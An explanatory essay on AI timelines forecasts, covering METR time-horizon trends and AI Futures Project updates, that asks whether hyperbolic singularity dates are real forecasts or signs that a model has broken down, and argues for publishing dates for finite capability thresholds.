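The December 2025 model still used the time horizon to predict the arrival of the "automated coder", a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model has 33 parameters, but METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing just one of them, which controls how much easier or harder each doubling gets, can move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler alternative has eight parameters.

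Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, did a similar check with his own settings. Replacing accelerating growth in the horizon with exponential growth delayed his forecast date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent AI models, even exponential growth gave a date of 2030.

Over the next eight months, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their median dates for the automated coder earlier.

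| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first shift to faster growth in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the original AI 2027 scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

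By August, the group had shifted the most weight from the time horizon to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Their simple version of this method has no singularity. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, meaning that AI adds 100% to a programmer's speed. He expected the added part to double every five months and put the automated coder at an uplift of 20. The added part must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the required uplift were 10, the date would be five months earlier. The required uplift again has a modest effect on the date, but here because it is a few doublings away, not because the curve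 is about to become vertical.

The full model combined this method with forecasts based on the time horizon and on AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. This agreement, which the AI Futures Project found encouraging, is weak evidence because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. The dates are also very uncertain. Lifland's August forecast gave a 10% chance of an automated coder before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

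Less than three months later, the group moved its dates again. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as the historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

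All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

These dates are close to those in the original AI 2027, but they don't depend on a horizon that goes to infinity. A superhuman AI researcher arrives between July and September 2027 if recent gains in research taste continue in a straight line, and in mid-2028 if the speedup that AI company staff report grows exponentially. The AI Futures Model's median is earlier, February 2027, if the forecasters keep only the simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The median is later if they also require a speedup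 of 1.2 in May.

The forecasters say METR's estimate is the biggest single reason they changed their minds, but it is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at 1.3 times, most of the acceleration behind the new dates would disappear.

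## Is a singularity date a forecast or a sign that the model has broken down?

Most people who publish singularity dates don't expect anything to become infinite. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) points out that even von Foerster and his colleagues did not mean that the world's population could become infinite. Researchers have instead interpreted the date in four ways.

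Some people read the date as a forecast of an event. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, a LessWrong post that fitted hyperbolas to AI time horizons, took the date as the time when AI could do any task a software engineer can do. *Technological Singularity as Idea* quotes Kurzweil's description of a "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", so fast that it appears infinite. On this view, the infinity is an exaggeration, but something dramatic still happens around that date.

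Johansen and Sornette write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime" but are not present in reality. They expected the change around 2052 and left open what would follow. Their scenarios include a severe recession on a dying Earth, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the colonisation of other planets, which could begin a new acceleration towards another singularity centuries later.

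*Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023) models technological change as the combining of existing goods into new ones. A singularity in such a model would mark "the point at which our model no longer applies" (quoted in Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto's 2025 *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*). Koppl and colleagues also call this a regime change, but on this reading the date describes the limits of a model and not necessarily an event in the world. Vernor Vinge had already joined the ideas of model breakdown and regime change in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which describes "a point where our models must be discarded".

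Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable, so that output might someday shoot up, plunge, or do one after the other. This conclusion doesn't depend on a date, so his fitted median of 2047 matters less than the positive feedback that produces it.

### Why the exact threshold may not matter

The best argument for treating t_c as a forecast is that a hyperbola passes every high but finite level shortly before it reaches infinity. Under the growth law, when x grows by a factor F, the time left shrinks by a factor F^b. For a curve that is now 50 years from its singularity, the table shows how much time remains when x has grown by each factor.

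| b | 10 times today's level | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 18 days | 26 minutes |
| 0.5 | 16 years | 19 months | 18 days |
| 0.2 | 32 years | 13 years | 3 years |
| 0.1 | 40 years | 25 years | 13 years |

With b at 1, defining an explosion as thousandfold growth gives almost the same date as defining it as millionfold growth. With b at 0.1, the two dates are more than 12 years apart, and the thousandfold date comes 25 years before t_c. The argument therefore works well for strong feedback but badly for weak feedback.

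Roodman's curve for gross world product rises from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, to $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, and to $1.9 quintillion 11 months later. Each of the last two increases is about sixtyfold, but the first takes nine years and the second takes less than one.

A threshold for the growth rate works the same way. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of 30% or more by 2043, four years before the median date for infinity. Open Philanthropy used the same 30% threshold to define explosive growth in a report on the rest of the century, so economists could observe whether explosive growth happens.

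The LessWrong hyperbola with b = ⅓ reaches month-long AI tasks 111 days before its singularity, year-long tasks 48 days before, and century-long tasks 10 days before. If AI had followed that curve, it would have passed all three milestones within 101 days, so nobody would have needed to decide which one counted.

### A disk that stops on time

A spinning coin shows how well this can work. As the coin settles on a table, it rolls around its rim faster and faster, then clatters to a halt. Euler's disk is a heavy toy version that can spin for more than two minutes. In the equations, its tilt angle shrinks to zero at t_c, and the contact point's speed around the rim becomes infinite.

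Thorne, Zareei and colleagues filmed such disks at 1,000 frames per second and fitted t_c to the last tenth of a second of motion (*Air Drag Controls the Finite-Time Singularity of Euler's Disk*, 2026). The fitted time usually fell about 3 milliseconds before the disk's last visible movement. No speed became infinite, apparently because the disk lost contact with the surface in its final moments.

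The law of motion even changes before the disk stops. Rolling friction takes most of the disk's energy, but air drag dominates in the final seconds. The change barely affects the stopping time because so little time remains when it happens.

This case is favourable for forecasting, however. Thorne and colleagues fitted the time afterwards, using data up to the end. More importantly, a disk that keeps losing energy has to stop. Its speed goes to infinity in the equations because its tilt goes to zero, and a real disk can lie flat. Slopes and currencies can also collapse before the predicted infinity, but a growing population or economy doesn't have to end at t_c.

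Johansen and Sornette use the same toy model to defend their prediction of a regime change. They argue that friction and finite size smooth out every real singularity, so the slowdown in population growth since 1970 could be the start of the transition they expected in 2052. They note that the gap of about 80 years is only 4% of the 2,000 years of data.

The comparison weakens the case for their date. An error of 3 milliseconds in a two-minute spin is about 0.003%, and the disk speeds up almost until it stops. Measuring the gap as a percentage of the record's length also makes the test easier to pass whenever someone finds older data. With Kremer's million-year population series, a 4% gap would be 40,000 years.

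If nobody has defined a regime change in advance, it is also easy to find one near the predicted date afterwards. *A Compact Mathematical Model* fits a hyperbola with b = ½ to world output up to 1973 and gets a singularity in 2005. Output had begun to leave the curve in the 1970s, three decades before that date, but the 2008 financial crisis came only three years after it and could be counted as the predicted change. Bellina and colleagues mention a 2005 date for output as an example of a prediction that looks strikingly accurate by coincidence.

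### The last date on which the law can hold

The threshold argument assumes that the growth law holds until x reaches the threshold. Often one can calculate when it must fail. The growth rate under the law is 1/(b·(t_c − t)), so if growth can never exceed some maximum, g_max, the law fails no later than

t_c − 1/(b·g_max)

For von Foerster's curve, b is 1.01 and t_c is late 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that a human population cannot grow by more than 4% a year. The law must then fail by early 2002, about 25 years before the singularity, when the curve gives 7.5 billion people. Doubling the ceiling to 8% moves that limit only to 2014. Anyone in 1960 who accepted the 4% ceiling could have calculated that the law would fail within 42 years.

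It actually had about eight years left, because growth peaked in 1968 at little more than half the illustrative ceiling. The formula gives the latest date on which the law can hold, but something else may end it sooner.

Physicists make the same kind of calculation. According to Physics World's *The physics of a spinning coin*, Keith Moffatt calculated that the theory of Euler's disk breaks down when the disk's vertical acceleration exceeds that of gravity, at about 100 rotations per second. He could therefore use the theory up to that speed and ignore its predictions beyond it.

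A ceiling on the growth rate matters to a forecast only if the process reaches it before the threshold of interest. Roodman suggests that treating growth as continuous may be reasonable at 1% a year but perhaps not at 1% an hour. With b at 0.55, his curve reaches 1% an hour about a week before its singularity, when GWP is roughly 400,000 times its 2019 level. A breakdown that late would hardly matter to anyone planning for an economic explosion. But if growth could not exceed 10% a year, the curve would fail around 2029, when GWP would be little more than twice its 2019 level.

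### A ceiling for AI

Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation of AI takes at least two weeks to build, four to train and two to test. Suppose also that each generation is finished before work on the next begins, and that no generation more than doubles the time horizon. Then the horizon cannot double in less than 56 days.

A doubling time of 56 days corresponds to a g_max of 0.69/56, or about 1.2% a day. On the LessWrong curve with b = ⅓ and a singularity on 15 November 2026, growth reaches that rate 242 days earlier, in mid-March 2026. The horizon on the curve is then about 16 hours, so the law fails before it reaches month-long tasks. The curve therefore would not have supported a forecast that used t_c as the approximate date for such tasks.

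The result is very different for the slower acceleration in METR's later measurements. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, b is about 0.07, and a current doubling time of 110 days puts the singularity in late 2032. The 56-day limit then takes effect about three years earlier, in October 2029. By then the horizon on the curve is about 180 years of human work, far beyond most thresholds that people care about.

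With weak feedback, the horizon doubles many times before its growth rate gets near the ceiling, so that curve remains usable for most practical purposes despite the delays that make the other one useless.

The limit on the growth rate depends heavily on the assumption that each generation brings at most one doubling. Ord shows that a feedback loop cannot produce a singularity unless its generation time, the time needed to go around the loop once, rapidly approaches zero. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity, but it does not cap the growth rate. If generations stay eight weeks long and each brings a larger improvement than the last, growth can keep accelerating.

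### Growth in steps

Under the growth law, every gain immediately starts producing further gains. Bellina and colleagues argue that this assumption creates the singularity. In their models, new things arise from combinations of existing ones, as in the work of Koppl and colleagues. The equations can reach infinity at a finite date when time is continuous, but when time advances in steps of fixed length, they give a finite number at every step, including those after t_c.

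The table shows this for the simple hyperbola that starts at 100, initially grows at 2% a year and reaches infinity in year 50. The third column shows the quantity when it is updated once a year. The last column shows continuous growth with the growth rate capped at 10% a year.

| Year | Continuous law | Yearly steps | Growth capped at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 195 | 200 |
| 40 | 500 | 437 | 500 |
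| 49 | 5,000 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| 50 | infinite | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| 60 | no meaningful value | about 2 × 10^38 | 3,700 |

With yearly steps, growth never reaches infinity, but it still explodes less than a decade late. The cap prevents both. Halfway to the singularity, all three columns are within 3% of one another. The capped curve is identical to the hyperbola until year 40, so even perfect data from those years could not reveal the cap.

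Bellina and colleagues give a less convincing example with Modis's list of milestones. Their continuous fit reaches infinity in about 2057. They then calculate future milestones one at a time, which puts the next two in 2045 and 2065, and conclude that the idea of a singularity does not apply to the discrete model.

But the steps in this calculation get shorter rather than keeping a fixed length. Each lasts until the next milestone and is about 0.66 times as long as the one before. Starting in 1970, the gaps are 45 years, 30 years, 20 years, 13 years and so on, and they add up to about 133 years. Infinitely many milestones would therefore arrive before about 2103, so moving in steps only postpones the singularity by some 45 years. A minimum gap between milestones would remove it, for the reason Ord gives.

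Bellina and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that t_c is practically unrelated to any coming slowdown, because a model without limits contains no information about when a limit will begin to matter. This is true of the fit alone, but if a ceiling is known from another source, the fit gives the latest date on which the growth law can hold.

When the limit is unknown, we can estimate how much longer a trend will last from how long it has lasted already. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates this with a geyser. If all you know is that it last erupted ten minutes ago, your median guess for the time until the next eruption is ten minutes. By the same rule, a trend that has lasted A years has an A/(A + T) chance of lasting at least T more. If AI progress has been accelerating for three years, it has a one in three chance of continuing to accelerate for the six years until 2032.

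The rule is crude, and its answer depends on when one thinks the trend began. By 1960, population growth had followed its latest accelerating curve since about 1700, so the rule gave only a 4% chance that the acceleration would end within ten years, but it ended in eight.

### Limits that early data hide

A sudden cap is artificial, but a gradual limit can be just as hard to see. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) fitted the growth law to the number of American patents and got a singularity in 2027, with b at about 1.14. One would expect b to be close to 1 if inventors combine earlier inventions in pairs, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of inventions. Bellina and colleagues, however, fit an ordinary exponential, which has no singularity, to American patents since 1900.

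Solé and colleagues then let inventions in their model become obsolete. In one version, an invention becomes steadily less likely to be used as newer ones accumulate, so only about the latest 500,000 matter much. While the total is far below 500,000, almost no inventions are obsolete and the total follows a hyperbola. Once the total is far above 500,000, the useful stock stops growing and new inventions arrive at a constant rate.

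With Solé and colleagues' illustrative values, the early hyperbola would reach infinity in 2000, but the full model settles into linear growth of about 200,000 new inventions a year. In 1963, inventors in the model are still more than 90% as likely to use the oldest invention as the newest. Someone who fitted a curve that year, 37 years before the predicted singularity, would have seen almost no sign of the declining use of older inventions that prevents it.

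Some kinds of ageing still allow a singularity. If old inventions fade according to a power law with exponent γ, and each new invention combines k earlier ones, a singularity still occurs whenever k·(1 − γ) is above 1. For pairs, γ must be below ½. Predicting whether growth will explode therefore requires knowing how quickly very old inventions lose their value, which can't be determined from the early growth curve.

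Removing the infinity from a growth model need not make growth smooth or safe. Roodman added to his simulation a stock of natural resources that slowly renews itself and that economic activity uses up. The renewal brought the economic explosion forward by about 1,000 years, but the explosion then exhausted the resources, and output fell to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, not least because the model doesn't allow people to change their behaviour as resources run out.

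This is good support for taking the singularity as a sign of instability, but that interpretation has its own weakness. A boom, a collapse, or a boom followed by a collapse would each confirm it. Only a long period of steady growth would count against it, and output per head in the leading economies has grown fairly steadily for two centuries. Roodman acknowledges the tension and thinks this steadiness could be temporary.

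### What evidence would settle it for AI?

A singularity date for AI would count as a forecast if fits made in successive years gave about the same t_c and AI passed finite thresholds when those fits predicted it would. The record so far is poor. Three of the five dates from the LessWrong hyperbola have passed, and *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than*, the reply to that post, found that an exponential fitted the original data better.

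Ord's condition also makes the length of the development cycle worth tracking. If AI companies took four months to produce a new generation, then two months, then one, a singularity could still describe the trend. If the horizon doubled faster while the cycle stayed the same length, progress could still be extraordinarily fast, but it would not reach infinity on a finite date.

To show a regime change, several measures that do not share data would have to change course together, close to a date published in advance. The forecaster would also need to say what change to expect, because otherwise a slowdown, a sudden jump or a shift from software to robotics could each be counted as confirmation.

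Doubling times that shrink for a while and then settle at about the length of a development cycle might be evidence that the model had stopped applying. The measure could also fail before the trend does. METR has warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a curve that becomes vertical beyond that point may reflect the test more than AI progress. The measure would also fail if the time horizon became infinite only because AI matched people at every task length.

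Setbacks would be the best test of instability. Under the growth law, progress depends on the current level of AI, so losing half of the AI systems that do research would lower the growth rate until they were replaced. If some outside factor determines the growth rate, it should soon recover. METR's estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests such feedback, but the estimate is very uncertain.

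The evidence for feedback is currently much stronger than the evidence for any date. This favours Roodman's reading of a singularity over treating its date as a forecast.

### What to publish instead of t_c

Dates for finite thresholds are more useful than t_c and easier to check. The table below gives these dates for METR's time horizon, starting from about 40 hours on 20 November 2026. The middle row uses the measured doubling times, 135 days in 2025 and 110 days now. The other rows raise one doubling time by 10% and lower the other by 10%, which is about the uncertainty in each. A working month is 167 hours, and a century is 100 working years.

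| Doubling time, 2025 and now | b | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks | Century-long tasks | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 and 121 days | 0 | July 2027 | October 2028 | December 2030 | none |
| 135 and 110 days | 0.07 | June 2027 | May 2028 | August 2029 | October 2032 |
| 149 and 99 days | 0.15 | May 2027 | January 2028 | October 2028 | July 2029 |

The fits differ by two months on when AI will be able to do month-long tasks and by nine months on year-long tasks, but they put the singularity in 2029, in 2032 or never. Most of the disagreement about the singularity date, t_c, is therefore about what happens after AI has passed the thresholds that matter most.

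The threshold dates also change little if there is a limit on how fast the horizon can double. If it could not double in less than 56 days, both singularities would disappear, but century-long tasks in the last row would come about three months later, in January 2029, and the other task dates would stay practically the same.

The table leaves out the errors in these dates. Today's horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which would move the dates in the first row by nearly five months. The date for century-long tasks in the last row would move by only about one month, because doublings are much shorter by then, and t_c would not move at all. The dates also apply only to self-contained, checkable tasks like METR's, and they assume that nobody slows progress on purpose.

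The interval for b should appear next to the dates. In this example it runs from about 0 to 0.15, so a reader can see that the data are consistent with ordinary exponential growth. A reader can't see that from a single date in 2032, even with a margin of a few years on either side.

The remaining number is the probability that growth is not heading for a singularity, either because b is zero or negative or because growth follows a different law. The AI Futures Project came close to publishing this probability when it reported that doublings get shorter in 38% of its simulations, counting only improvements in research taste.
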